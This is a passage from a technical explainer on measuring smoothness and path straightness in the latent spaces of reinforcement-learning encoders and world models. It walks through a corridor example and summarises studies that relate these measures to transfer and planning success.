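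## How is smoothness measured in a trained network, and does it predict anything?

In the corridor we could compute every slope by hand, because the robot can act in only five cells. An Atari game or a robot's camera produces too many observations for that, so testers work from a sample. They compare pairs of sampled states, look at which states are neighbours in latent space, or change the input slightly and measure how far the latent state moves. Several groups have checked whether agents that score well on these tests go on to learn or plan better.

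### Slopes between pairs of states

For a slope test, the tester lets some policy act for a while and records the latent state φᵢ and the value Vᵢ of each situation. Every pair of situations then has a slope:

slope(i, j) = |Vᵢ − Vⱼ| / ‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖

The slope between cells 2 and 5 is 0.271 under the room encoder and 0.090 under the step encoder, which places the cells three times as far apart.

The largest slope in the sample estimates the head's Lipschitz constant, and it can never exceed the true value because a sample contains only some of the pairs. If the robot moves at random and never reaches cell 5, the steepest remaining pair under the room encoder is cells 2 and 4, with a slope of 0.121, so the tester would report less than half the true constant. The policy that collects the data can therefore make a network look smoother than it is.

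Wang and colleagues, who used the complexity inequality to argue for a small Lipschitz constant, measured the average slope instead of the maximum. A single steep spot can give a mostly smooth network the same maximum as a network that is steep everywhere, and they found that the average separated their networks better. But the theorems about values and plans require a limit on the slope between every pair, which an average doesn't provide. Under the room encoder, for example, the average over the ten pairs of cells is 0.130, even though one pair is twice as steep.

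### The problem of scale

Slopes also depend on the scale of the latent space, as the complexity inequality showed. Multiplying every latent state by ten lowers the slope between cells 2 and 5 to 0.027 under the room encoder and 0.009 under the step encoder. The agent has learned nothing from this change, and the next layer can undo it by dividing its weights by ten.

Dividing all latent distances by a typical distance within the same latent space cancels any change of scale. Typical distance can be defined in more than one way, and the choice affects the result even in the corridor.

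| Measure | Room encoder | Step encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope, raw | 0.130 | 0.086 |
| Average slope, distances divided by their mean | 0.175 | 0.172 |
| Average slope, distances divided by the largest | 0.291 | 0.344 |
| Largest slope, raw | 0.271 | 0.100 |
| Largest slope, distances divided by the largest | 0.606 | 0.400 |

The step encoder looks much smoother on the raw average. Most of that difference comes from scale, since counting steps spreads the cells further apart than the room does. Dividing by the mean distance makes the two encoders almost equal, and dividing by the largest distance makes the room encoder look smoother. Judged by the largest slope, the step encoder looks smoother under either normalisation. A reported smoothness score is hard to interpret unless the tester names the normalisation and checks that another reasonable one gives the same ranking.

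In its tests of world models, *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) uses another correction, dividing latent distances by √(2D), where D is the number of dimensions. If two latent states are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, their difference has a variance of 2 in each dimension, so their squared distance averages 2D. A typical distance after the division is then about 1. This makes models of different sizes comparable, but it assumes that each dimension has a spread of about 1, so multiplying the latent states by ten would still change the result.

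Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*, train part of the latent state to change slowly and measure the change relative to the overall spread:

slowness = average of ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖² / (2 × total variance of z)

Shrinking the latent states cannot lower this ratio. The ratio also distinguishes the two corridor encoders, which raw temporal coherence could not. Over cells 1 to 5, it is 0.625 for the room encoder and 0.25 for the step encoder.

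### Distance to the next state

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea in a test they call dynamics awareness. It needs only a set of recorded transitions, with no values. For each state, the tester measures the latent distance to the state that followed it and to a random state from the data set:

dynamics awareness = 1 − (average distance to the successor) / (average distance to a random state)

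The score is close to 1 when successors are much closer than random states, and it can be negative when they are further away. Rescaling all distances by the same factor does not change it. Suppose the robot walks forward from each of the five cells, and the random state is drawn from the same five. The successor is always one unit away. Random cells are on average 1.08 units away under the room encoder and 1.6 under the step encoder, so the scores are 0.07 and 0.375. The step encoder scores higher because it keeps cells apart when the robot needs many moves to get between them.

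The score can also be high for an encoder that doesn't represent the robot. Suppose daylight moves slowly across the corridor floor during the recording. If an encoder represents only the daylight, its output changes very little between consecutive frames and a lot between random frames, so it scores close to 1. Moves into walls also inflate the score, because the robot stays in place and the distance to the successor is zero.

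### What nearest neighbours have in common

Other tests use only the order of latent distances, not their size. The tester picks a state, finds its k nearest neighbours in latent space, and checks whether they agree on something that matters. Echchahed and Castro list action values, action probabilities and time steps as candidates. A person can also judge whether the neighbours' images show similar situations, which requires no access to the true state.

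These tests don't depend on scale, because multiplying the latent states by ten leaves every state's neighbours unchanged. But they can be too easy to pass. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a state's neighbours are often just the frames before and after it, and even an untrained network will score well. Excluding neighbours from the same episode helps. An agent that nearly always takes the same action will also score well on action agreement.

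When the tester knows the true state, for example in a simulator, the usual measure is KNN-MSE, for "k-nearest-neighbour mean squared error". Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *S-RL Toolbox*, define it for a latent state z as

KNN-MSE(z) = (1/k) Σ ‖s − s′‖²

where s is the true state behind z, and the sum runs over the true states s′ of its k nearest latent neighbours. A low score means that latent neighbours are also neighbours in reality.

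The tester still has to decide what the true state is. For cell 5 with k = 2, the nearest neighbours are cells 2 and 4 under the room encoder, and cells 4 and 3 under the step encoder. If the true state is the robot's position in the room, the room encoder has the lower error, 1 compared with 1.5. If it is the number of steps along the corridor, the step encoder has the lower error, 2.5 compared with 5. Robotics papers usually take the true state to be a physical position, so the test favours room-like encoders.

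Raffin and colleagues' own results show that an encoder can have a good KNN-MSE and still be poor for control. In one task, a simulated car has to reach a target whose position changes between episodes. An encoder trained with robotic priors had a KNN-MSE of 0.09, the lowest of the learned encoders, compared with 0.72 for an autoencoder. But after two million steps, PPO agents using the robotic-priors encoder earned an average reward of 5.4, compared with 138.5 for the autoencoder, 163.4 for a random encoder, and 229.7 for agents given the true state.

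The correlations between latent and true variables suggest an explanation. With robotic priors, no latent variable had a correlation above 0.2 with either coordinate of the car's position, but the correlations with the target's coordinates reached 0.41 and 0.66. The target doesn't move during an episode, so an encoder that mostly represents the target's position places states from the same episode close together. That may be enough to produce passable neighbourhoods, but an agent also needs the car's position to steer it.

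The same study does give some support for smoothness. Raffin and colleagues watched the autoencoder's latent state live while the car moved and saw it jump, even when the autoencoder reconstructed images well. They concluded that these jumps hinder learning, but did not measure this effect separately.

### Sensitivity to small changes

The tests so far compare whole situations. A tester can also measure how far the latent state moves when the observation changes slightly. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every latent number with respect to every pixel, gives this response exactly for infinitesimal changes. Its norm is the largest factor by which it stretches any input direction. Alternatively, the tester can change the image o by a chosen amount δ, run the encoder φ again, and compute the finite difference ‖φ(o + δ) − φ(o)‖ / ‖δ‖.

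The Jacobian norm covers every direction in which the input can change, and for an image the steepest direction may be a speckle pattern that no camera would produce. With finite differences, the tester can choose meaningful changes, such as moving the robot by one pixel or switching the lamp. Ideally, the encoder is sensitive to the robot's position but not to the lamp, and a single overall norm combines the two sensitivities into one number. Low sensitivity can also mean that the encoder ignores its input.

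Jacobians provide another way to estimate a Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable function on a convex region, the constant equals the largest Jacobian norm in that region, so the largest norm among sampled points is again a lower bound. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, prefer this method to pairwise slopes, because the slopes gave them worse estimates and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size. The slope between two distant points averages the steepness between them, so a short steep stretch barely affects it.

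A network's weights give an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. Each layer stretches distances by at most its Lipschitz constant, so the whole network stretches them by at most the product of these constants. For an ordinary layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and common activation functions add no stretching. The calculation takes little compute and needs no data, but the result can be far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they return the original input, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the layer constants is 100. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) explains that the product is tight only if the direction that one layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most.

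Khromov and Singh measured the gap between the two bounds in image classifiers. In a toy problem with two inputs, the largest sampled Jacobian norm was 135.8 and the product of layer norms was 389.1. A dense search of a million points found a maximum of 144.2, close to the sampled figure. For ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. To check whether their sample had missed much steeper regions, they searched blends of the images with the highest norms and found norms less than twice as high. So the sampled bound seems the better guide to the network's smoothness, at least for inputs that resemble the data. However, computing it on all of ImageNet, about 1.2 million images, would take almost as much computation as training the network.

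Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network. Syed and Hu (2025) review tighter upper bounds in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. The best of these, LipSDP, solves an optimisation problem that accounts for how activation functions behave, but it does not scale to very large networks. Syed and Hu's own formulas avoid the optimisation and improve on the previous fast method. Khromov and Singh could report only sampled estimates for standard transformers, because the layer-product bound does not exist for the usual attention mechanism.

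It is therefore much easier to prove that a network is rough somewhere, which takes only one steep pair, than to prove that it is smooth everywhere. This makes the guarantees for world models hard to use. *DeepMDP* requires the transition constant to be below 1.11 when the discount is 0.9. If the upper bound is 2.7 times the true constant, as in the toy problem, it can confirm this only for models whose true constant is below about 0.41. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), which derives a similar condition for safety filters, says that the continuity properties of world models' latent spaces are poorly understood in general.

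### Do smoother encoders transfer better?

Wang and colleagues' study, first posted in 2022, is still an unusually large attempt to relate such measurements to later learning. They trained DQN agents to find a goal in a maze of 15 × 15 pixels. The agent saw its position but not the goal, and earned a reward of 1 for reaching it. Once an agent could finish 100 consecutive episodes within 100 steps each, the researchers froze its encoder and attached an untrained value head. They trained this head for 100,000 steps on each of 173 goal positions and compared it with a full network trained from scratch on the same goal.

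The researchers varied the encoders' properties by adding auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions such as the next latent state or the agent's coordinates, and by changing the activation function. Some encoders used ReLU, the standard choice, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Others used the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), which sorts each number into one of 20 bins and outputs mostly zeros. Thirty designs with five runs each gave 150 encoders and 25,950 combinations of encoder and goal.

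The researchers measured six properties on 1,000 transitions from a random policy. Besides dynamics awareness, the one closest to smoothness is complexity reduction:

complexity reduction = 1 − L_rep / L_max

L_rep is the average slope of value against latent distance, and L_max is the largest L_rep of any encoder at any time in the study. Dividing by L_max puts the scores between 0 and 1, but they still depend on the scale of the latent states. Because all encoders share the same L_max, enlarging one encoder's latent states can still raise its score. Including one encoder with a very high L_rep in the study would also raise the other encoders' scores.

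A third property, diversity, does correct for scale. It divides value differences and latent distances by their maximums in the sample, takes the ratio of value difference to latent distance for each pair, caps it at 1, and subtracts the average from 1. A diverse encoder keeps situations apart even when their values are similar, which should help when the goal moves.

The encoders that transferred best had high complexity reduction, medium-high dynamics awareness, medium to medium-high diversity, medium orthogonality (how little the latent states overlap) and medium sparsity (how many of their numbers are zero). Encoders with an extreme value of any property were never the best. FTA encoders transferred well to nearly all goals. Many ReLU encoders did very well on goals similar to the original one but did worse than learning from scratch on dissimilar ones.

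The link with smoothness is clearest between the FTA and ReLU encoders. Every FTA encoder had higher complexity reduction than every ReLU encoder. Scale could explain part of this difference, because an FTA latent state has 640 numbers and half of the ReLU encoders produced only 32, which makes raw distances hard to compare. But scale cannot explain all of it, because diversity also separated the two groups with no overlap.

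Among ReLU encoders, transfer clearly worsened as complexity reduction fell, but the best FTA encoders were at the low end of their group for complexity reduction and diversity. ReLU encoders with almost the same scores could also transfer very differently. Wang and colleagues preferred the average slope to the maximum partly because it correlated better with transfer, which somewhat inflates the reported correlation. The results support treating a very steep value head as a rough warning of poor transfer more than they support choosing the smoothest encoder.

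Learning values for five extra goals as an auxiliary task improved the ReLU encoders and raised their dynamics awareness, but it harmed the FTA encoders and lowered theirs. This hints that dynamics awareness makes an encoder better. It can't establish that, because the auxiliary task also changed other properties, including orthogonality.

### The same tests in Atari

Wang and colleagues repeated the measurements on Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. They trained it on the default mode of three Atari games for 200 million frames, froze the encoder, and trained new heads on other modes, where cars might drive faster, for example. The trained encoders generally transferred to these modes, but encoders left at their random starting weights generally did not.

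| Game | Average slope, random encoder | Average slope, trained encoder | Dynamics awareness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 4.178 | 0.029 | rose |
| Space Invaders | 6.908 | 0.228 | fell |
| Breakout | 6.034 | 0.229 | fell |

The average slope fell by a factor of between 26 and 144, but a large part of that fall probably came from a change in scale rather than a gain in smoothness. Latent distances probably grew relative to the range of values, as in the example of multiplying everything by ten. Diversity, which corrects for scale as the raw slopes do not, rose only slightly, although the cap in its formula may hide some of the change.

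Dynamics awareness ended at a medium-low level in all three games, whereas the best encoders in the maze had medium-high levels. Untrained encoders started fairly high in Space Invaders and Breakout, because successive frames look alike and a random network tends to give similar images similar latent states. A successful agent can therefore score lower than the random network it started from. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have made distant moments of a well-played game look more alike, since the player keeps removing objects from the screen. They conclude that high dynamics awareness depends on the environment and may be unnecessary for good performance.

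### Smoothness compared with information

An earlier robotics paper, *Towards Learning Controllable Representations of Physical Systems* (Haninger, Vicente Garcia and Krüger, 2020), considered smoothness alongside the principle it started from, that each latent state should correspond to only one true state. This matters because a controller can't respond differently to situations that look identical to it. One way to test for this correspondence is to estimate the mutual information between latent and true states, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

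Their other test derives from smoothness. If the encoder turns a true state s into a latent state z of the same dimension, then

H(z) − E[ln |det J|] ≤ H(s)

H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the states are spread, and J is the Jacobian of z with respect to s. The two sides are equal exactly when z determines s. A good encoder should therefore produce latent states that are widely spread but change little when the true state changes slightly. If successive true states differ by random noise of equal size in every direction, the average step ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖ can stand in for the Jacobian, which is a reason to want temporal smoothness.

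Haninger and colleagues point out that shrinking all latent states reduces the Jacobian term. But it reduces the entropy term H(z) by the same amount, so the left side doesn't change. Their argument therefore supports smoothness only when the spread of the latent states is fixed.

They tested this in a simulation where a robot pushes a peg into a hole whose position varies. They trained several versions of a variational autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input while a penalty keeps the latent states close to a standard normal distribution. One version also penalized ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖, the distance between consecutive latent states. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, then learned to insert the peg using the frozen encoder's latent states and the robot's own sensor readings, with ten runs each.

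Mutual information correlated strongly with how well the robot learned. So did the error of an ordinary probe, a small network trained to recover the true state from the latent state. The probe is also simpler to run. The combined measure of entropy and smoothness correlated with learning in the same direction, but more weakly.

Raw smoothness predicted control performance less well. Weakening the autoencoder's penalty let the latent states drift further apart over time, which made the encoders less smooth by raw distance but much better for control. Adding the smoothness penalty increased both information and performance when the autoencoder's penalty was weak, and made little difference when it was strong. Haninger and colleagues found that the architecture and the strength of the autoencoder's penalty mattered far more than the smoothness penalty. They tested one task and one family of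 encoders, and called for wider experiments.

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) later studied a different kind of agent, one with memory, whose latent state should hold a belief, meaning a probability for each possible true state. The estimated mutual information correlated with return in every environment, with coefficients between 0.53 and 0.82 when all network types were pooled. For single network types, the coefficients ranged from 0.29 to 0.93, so the strength of the correlation depends a good deal on the network.

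More information is not always better, though. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separately measures the information latent states hold about the training level, the value and the dynamics. It cites an earlier finding that PPO agents with a shared encoder generalise better to new levels when the encoder holds less information about the value. An encoder can therefore predict values very well in training and still be a poor choice for new levels, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' case for diversity.

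### Newer tests in world models

World models allow a more direct comparison, because many of them plan with latent distances. Ren and colleagues measured smoothness and content on held-out data, and measured planning success separately. To measure smoothness, they encoded a steady motion, such as a walk through a maze, and divided the length of the latent path by its length after smoothing with a short moving average. This ratio is close to 1 for a smooth path and higher for a jagged one. They also computed the rank correlation between latent distance and true distance, which in a maze is the length of the shortest walkable route. To measure content, they tested how well a linear probe could recover variables such as a block's position.

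They compared several ways to prevent collapse. One common method, which holds the target latent state fixed during each update, often produced jagged paths. Their own method, SVReg, only requires the latent states to vary enough in every direction, and it produced smoother paths. In tasks where the agent moves only itself, smoother paths were associated with higher success rates. SVReg reached 96.4 per cent of the harder goals in a U-shaped maze, which is much like our corridor, while the fixed-target method reached 65.0 per cent.

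When the robot had to move a cube, the order reversed, and SVReg fell below the fixed-target method's 80.4 per cent. The smoother latent space had lost information about the object. A cube usually lies still and moves only on contact, so its position is hard to predict from the robot's actions. SVReg penalises whatever the model cannot predict, which removes noise but can also remove the cube. In a simplified simulation of an arm and an object, with too few latent dimensions for both, SVReg produced the smoothest representation of the arm but left out the object in about half of the runs. Adding slow-changing channels and a predictor that copies the current latent state by default restored the object and improved planning. The study supports Haninger and colleagues' decision to measure information alongside smoothness, since a smoothness test alone would not have detected that the cube was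 missing.

Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026), in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, used a Jacobian test to measure how strongly LeWorldModel's predicted next latent state responds to a small change in the action. They trained versions of the model with progressively stronger penalties on bends in the latent path. The penalty generally reduced this sensitivity in all four tasks, but its effect on planning varied by task. At the strongest setting, success rose from 90.0 to 99.0 per cent in a two-room navigation task and from 76.7 to 87.3 per cent in a task with a cube, but fell from 94.7 to 20.7 per cent in PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place.

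The amount of smoothing does not explain why it helps in some tasks and hurts in others. In the cube task, the squared action response fell by 83 per cent and planning improved. In PushT, a weaker penalty reduced it by only 52 per cent, but success still fell to 54.7 per cent. A planner chooses among action sequences by comparing their predicted outcomes, so a model that hardly responds to actions can make the sequences too similar to tell apart. Zhu and colleagues found that smoothing generally brought the predicted outcomes closer together but preserved more of the differences along the direction of the goal, which may be why some tasks benefit.

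Some researchers now measure smoothness only where it affects planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) computes the ratio of latent distance to true distance for pairs of the 30 best candidate plans in a PushT problem. It describes its measurements as diagnostics that are consistent with its theory but not proof of it.

Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) argue in *VIScore* that tests of encoded latent states leave out too much. They compared two training penalties that push latent states towards the same Gaussian distribution, and only one improved planning on unfamiliar data. Their score therefore also measures what the predictor can reach from an encoded state and how often the planner's search exploits false predictions. It was the only metric they tried that predicted planning success better than a constant guess in every test scenario.

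## Do world models turn motion into straight latent paths, and does that help planning?

The smoothness tests measure how far the latent state moves. Several recent studies of world models also look at the direction in which it moves. As an agent acts, its latent states trace a path, and straightness measures whether each step along this path points the same way as the step before. If vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ is the step taken at time t, then

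straightness = average of vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖)

Each term is the cosine of the angle between two successive steps. It is 1 when the path continues straight, 0 when it turns at a right angle and −1 when it doubles back.

In the corridor, the robot gets from cell 2 to cell 5 by moving left, down and then right, so it turns twice. In room coordinates both turns are right angles, so both cosines are 0. The step count rises by 1 on every move, so under the step encoder both cosines are 1. Over the walk from cell 1 to cell 6, the straight stretches raise the room encoder's average cosine to 0.5, while the step encoder's average stays at 1.

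An encoder can also get a perfect score of 1 without representing the robot at all. For example, if a clock is in view of the camera, the encoder could output only the elapsed time. A tester can detect this by making the robot turn round. When the robot walks from cell 2 to cell 3 and back, the step encoder scores −1 but the clock encoder still scores 1. Frequent turns lower the score of any encoder that tracks the robot, so scores are comparable only between models tested on the same trajectories.

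### Direction and step size

Unlike slowness, which depends on the length of the steps, straightness depends only on their direction. It distinguishes the two corridor encoders, which raw temporal coherence could not do.

The two properties are still related. Between two fixed endpoints, the path with the smallest total of ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖² is a straight line with equal steps, so a penalty on step size can straighten a path. But a network can lower this penalty by moving all its latent states closer together, without changing how straight the paths are.

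Unrelated points in a high-dimensional space score about −0.5 on average, so chance would not give a score of 0. Steady motion can also score −0.5. When a white dot crosses a black screen at one pixel per frame, each new frame switches one pixel off and the next one on, so successive steps in pixel space have a cosine of −0.5. The corridor encoder with a separate output for each cell scores −0.5 for the same reason, although it is very easy to read.

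Some motion cannot become straight in any latent space. If a robot circles a pillar in eight moves and the encoder depends only on the robot's position, the latent path must also close. Even if that path forms a regular octagon, its straightness is only 0.71.

### From human vision to planning

The idea comes from research on human vision. In 2019 Olivier Hénaff, Robbe Goris and Eero Simoncelli proposed that the visual system turns complex natural videos into straighter paths in its internal representation (the perceptual straightening hypothesis). Straight paths are easy to extrapolate because the next state is roughly the current state plus the last step.

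Ross Goroshin and colleagues had already tried something similar in 2015, when they penalised curvature in learned representations of video. Later work found straightening in pretrained image networks and in language models that predict the next word. Maes and colleagues mention that the straightness of an image network's features helps to tell AI-generated videos from real ones. As far as Wang, Bounou and colleagues knew, their 2026 paper, *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, was the first to study how straightening affects world models and planning.

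A planner that compares latent distances has a further reason to want straight paths. On a straight path that ends at the goal, every step reduces the distance to the goal. On a bent path, the right move can increase it:

| Distance to cell 6 from | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room encoder | 1 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 2 | 1 |
| Step encoder | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

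Under the room encoder, a robot in cell 1 seems to be nearly at the goal, and the first two correct moves seem to take it further away. A planner that looks only a few moves ahead would keep the robot in cell 1.

Straight paths are different from linear dynamics, which control researchers have long sought. For example, if each latent state is the previous one rotated by 30 degrees, the dynamics are linear but the path follows a circle.

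### Training a model to straighten its paths

Wang, Bounou and colleagues train an encoder and a predictor together by minimising

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ (1 − Cₜ)

where Cₜ is the cosine between two successive latent steps, and λ sets the strength of the straightening. To help prevent collapse, they hold the target zₜ₊₁ fixed during each update. Training uses no rewards, and the method does not require expert demonstrations.

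The experiments used two kinds of encoder. One is a residual network (ResNet), a standard image network, trained from scratch. The other starts from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network that describes each of 196 image patches with 384 numbers. DINOv2 was kept frozen, and a small projector was trained to reduce the 384 numbers to 8. In the main experiments with patches, another small network summarises all the patches in 128 numbers, and the straightening loss applies to this summary. The predictor still works on the patches, as does the planner in the standard tests, so the planner does not use the space that the loss directly straightens. Applying the loss to the patches themselves also improved planning, but by less.

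The paths in frozen DINOv2 features were highly curved. Training on prediction alone generally made them straighter, probably because a path without abrupt turns is easier to predict. But with the projector, this effect was weakest in UMaze, a U-shaped maze like our corridor, where planning also improved least. Without the straightening loss, the ResNet with patch features had extremely curved paths in three of the four tasks, and planning in those tasks was very poor. Adding the loss straightened paths further and more reliably.

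To test whether straightening made latent distances more useful, the researchers coloured every position in a maze by its latent distance from a target. They compared this map with one of true shortest-path distances, computed with a search algorithm. The two maps looked quite different with frozen DINOv2 features but matched closely after straightening. The training trajectories had wandered through the maze, so the model had not simply learned how long the recorded routes took.

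They also built a maze in which an agent that touches the right-hand wall instantly reappears on the left. The two sides are far apart in the image but one step apart in time. After straightening, the latent distances came much closer to the true travel distances. In one example, the agent with straightening used the teleporter to reach its target, while the agent without it got stuck in a corner. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than visual similarity. But the teleporter works in only one direction, and latent distance is the same in both directions, so no arrangement of latent states could match the travel distances exactly.

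Ren and colleagues found that planning success in their mazes tracked the jaggedness of the latent paths but not the rank correlation between latent and true distance, which is a reason for caution about distance maps. Their planner takes many short steps and replans after each, so it depends mostly on the local shape of the space. When they tried straightening with first-person views, in a model that held its prediction targets fixed as Wang, Bounou and colleagues do, the latent space mixed up positions from across the maze.

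### How much planning improved

Each test gave the planner an image of a goal that the agent could reach within 25 moves. In the block-pushing task PushT, the planner also received measurements of the agent's own state. The planner started from a sequence of actions and improved it by gradient descent on the predicted distance to the goal. In the open-loop tests, the agent carried out the whole plan without new observations. In the other tests, it replanned along the way. The table gives success rates in per cent for the two encoders with patch features, before and after adding the straightening loss.

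| Encoder | Task | Open-loop | With replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with projector | Two rooms with a door | 80.0 → 90.7 | 90.7 → 100 |
| DINOv2 with projector | UMaze | 44.0 → 94.0 | 81.3 → 100 |
| DINOv2 with projector | Medium maze | 72.0 → 82.7 | 96.7 → 98.7 |
| DINOv2 with projector | PushT | 70.0 → 77.3 | 78.7 → 85.3 |
| ResNet | Two rooms with a door | 1.3 → 84.7 | 6.7 → 100 |
| ResNet | UMaze | 14.7 → 64.7 | 66.0 → 98.7 |
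| ResNet | Medium maze | 18.7 → 80.7 | 57.3 → 99.3 |
| ResNet | PushT | 71.3 → 70.7 | 70.7 → 91.3 |

With open-loop planning, straightening helped both encoders more in the navigation tasks than in PushT. The projector gained most in UMaze, where the shortest route doubles back, and the ResNet gained most in the two-room task. In PushT, the ResNet gained nothing with open-loop planning but about 20 percentage points with replanning. When the goal was 50 moves away, straightening raised the ResNet's success rate with replanning from 48.0 to 98.7 per cent in the medium maze, but only from 29.3 to 33.3 per cent in PushT. The projector's success rate in PushT fell from 26.7 to 24.0 per cent.

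The ResNet's near-total failures without straightening probably exaggerate the benefit, since Wang, Bounou and colleagues suspect that its features had degraded. When they trained the patch models without the straightening loss, they used a tenth of the usual learning rate because the models deteriorated badly at the normal rate. The loss therefore seems to have stabilised training as well as changed the latent geometry, and the success rates don't show how much each effect contributed.

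The projector's benefit also depends on the planner. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them. It takes about ten times as long as gradient descent here but gets stuck less easily. With CEM, the projector's open-loop gain in UMaze shrank from 50 points to 19, and in the medium maze its success fell from 92.7 to 86.7 per cent. So a good part of the improvement in the table comes from making the problem easier for a simple planner, which makes less difference to a stronger one.

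The study also tested the older approach of penalising ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖². In open-loop PushT with the DINOv2 projector, this smoothness penalty didn't help at any weight tried, and larger weights generally hurt. A contrastive loss, which pulls together frames close in time and pushes apart frames far apart in time, did no better. Wang, Bounou and colleagues note that the contrastive loss can push apart states that are actually close if the recorded agent took a long route between them. This comparison covers only one task and one encoder, but it suggests that the benefit of straightening doesn't come from making latent states change more slowly.

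### What the theory guarantees

Wang, Bounou and colleagues also prove that straightening helps gradient descent, at least for a linear model

zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + B aₜ

where A carries the latent state forward and B adds the effect of the action. They call the model ε-straight if ‖A − I‖ ≤ ε, where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. When ε is 0, the latent state moves only when the agent acts, and repeating one action moves it along a straight line.

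The planner looks for the K actions that bring the final latent state closest to the goal. For a linear model, the squared distance to the goal is a bowl-shaped function of the actions. The bowl can be steep in some directions and shallow in others. Gradient descent has to take small steps to avoid overshooting in the steep directions, so it crawls along the shallow ones. The condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero curvature, measures how severe this problem is. The theorem limits it to

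κ ≤ κ(B)² · ((1 + ε) / (1 − ε))^(2(K−1))

where κ(B) measures how unevenly the latent state responds to different actions.

The standard planning tests use K = 5 model steps, so the effect of the first action passes through A four more times before the plan ends. If ε is 0.3, four passes can stretch one direction to 1.3⁴, or 2.86, times its length and shrink another to 0.7⁴, or 0.24, of its length, a ratio of 11.9. Curvature depends on the square of the effect, so the second factor of the bound is the square of this ratio, about 141. If ε is 0.1, that factor is only about 5.

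These figures overstate the danger, because later actions pass through A fewer times. A tighter inequality in the proof accounts for this and gives 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 9.7 for ε = 0.3. Straightening still helps, but far less than under the simple formula.

The theorem also assumes that the agent has as many action dimensions as latent dimensions. With fewer action dimensions, it applies only to the part of the latent space that actions can reach, and only under extra assumptions. Wang, Bounou and colleagues offer no such theorem for the nonlinear networks they use as predictors, but they show one PushT example in which the planner's cost became closer to bowl-shaped after straightening.

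A larger gap lies between ε and the cosine that the tester measures. In the linear model, the change from one latent step to the next is

vₜ₊₁ − vₜ = (A − I) vₜ + B (aₜ₊₁ − aₜ)

A path can therefore bend because A bends it or because the agent changed its action. If the actions and step lengths stay constant, only the first term remains, and a cosine of C means that A − I maps a step of length 1 to a vector of length √(2(1 − C)). To get ε down to 0.1, the cosine has to be at least 0.995. A cosine of 0.69 would mean an ε of at least 0.79, for which even the tighter inequality allows a condition number of about 144. If the agent changes its actions, a low cosine may reflect only those changes.

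Even a perfect score doesn't determine ε, because it measures only the directions in which the agent moved. Suppose the latent state consists of a cart's position and velocity, and the cart coasts at constant speed. Its path is perfectly straight, but A adds the velocity to the position at every step, which makes ε equal to 1, and the theorem requires ε to be below 1. Wang, Bounou and colleagues acknowledge that the argument needs varied training trajectories that together cover the latent space. A tester therefore can't tell from the score whether the guarantee applies, and the return bounds from Lipschitz constants have the same problem.

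### Straight paths without a straightening loss

LeWorldModel has no loss term for straightness, but Maes and colleagues found that its latent paths in PushT became steadily straighter during training. The paths ended up straighter than those of PLDM, a world model trained with a penalty on the distance between consecutive latent states. LeWorldModel also planned better in PushT, succeeding 96 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for PLDM.

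Maes and colleagues suspect that the straightness comes from a gap in their training objective. The penalty that prevents collapse spreads out the latent states separately at each time step but doesn't control how one step relates to the next, so the encoder can simplify the path. They call this a form of "temporal collapse" and think it helps because the planning results were good. But LeWorldModel and PLDM differ in their whole training objective, so comparing them can't show that straightness caused the difference in planning results. PLDM planned better in the simpler two-room task.

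*Sub-JEPA* (2026) applies a similar penalty within smaller subspaces of the latent space, again without a loss for straightness. It reports straighter paths than LeWorldModel's in both PushT and OGBench-Cube, a task in which a simulated robot arm picks up a cube and puts it somewhere else. The paper suggests that the straighter paths may explain its gains in planning.

*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in the same cube task. Its first version replaced LeWorldModel's penalty with inverse dynamics, which recovers actions from two successive latent states and is also used in *Sensorimotor World Models*. A second version added state alignment, which requires the measured physical state, such as positions and velocities, to be recoverable from the same two latent states.

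| Model | Straightness | Transition dimensions | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.69 | 17 | 74% |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.62 | 30.2 | 85% |
| Inverse dynamics and state alignment | 0.55 | 32.8 | 87% |

The number of transition dimensions is the number of directions needed to account for 95 per cent of the squared length of the latent steps, averaged over 100 trajectories. The full latent space has 192 dimensions. The model with the straightest latent paths used about half as many directions as the others and planned worst.

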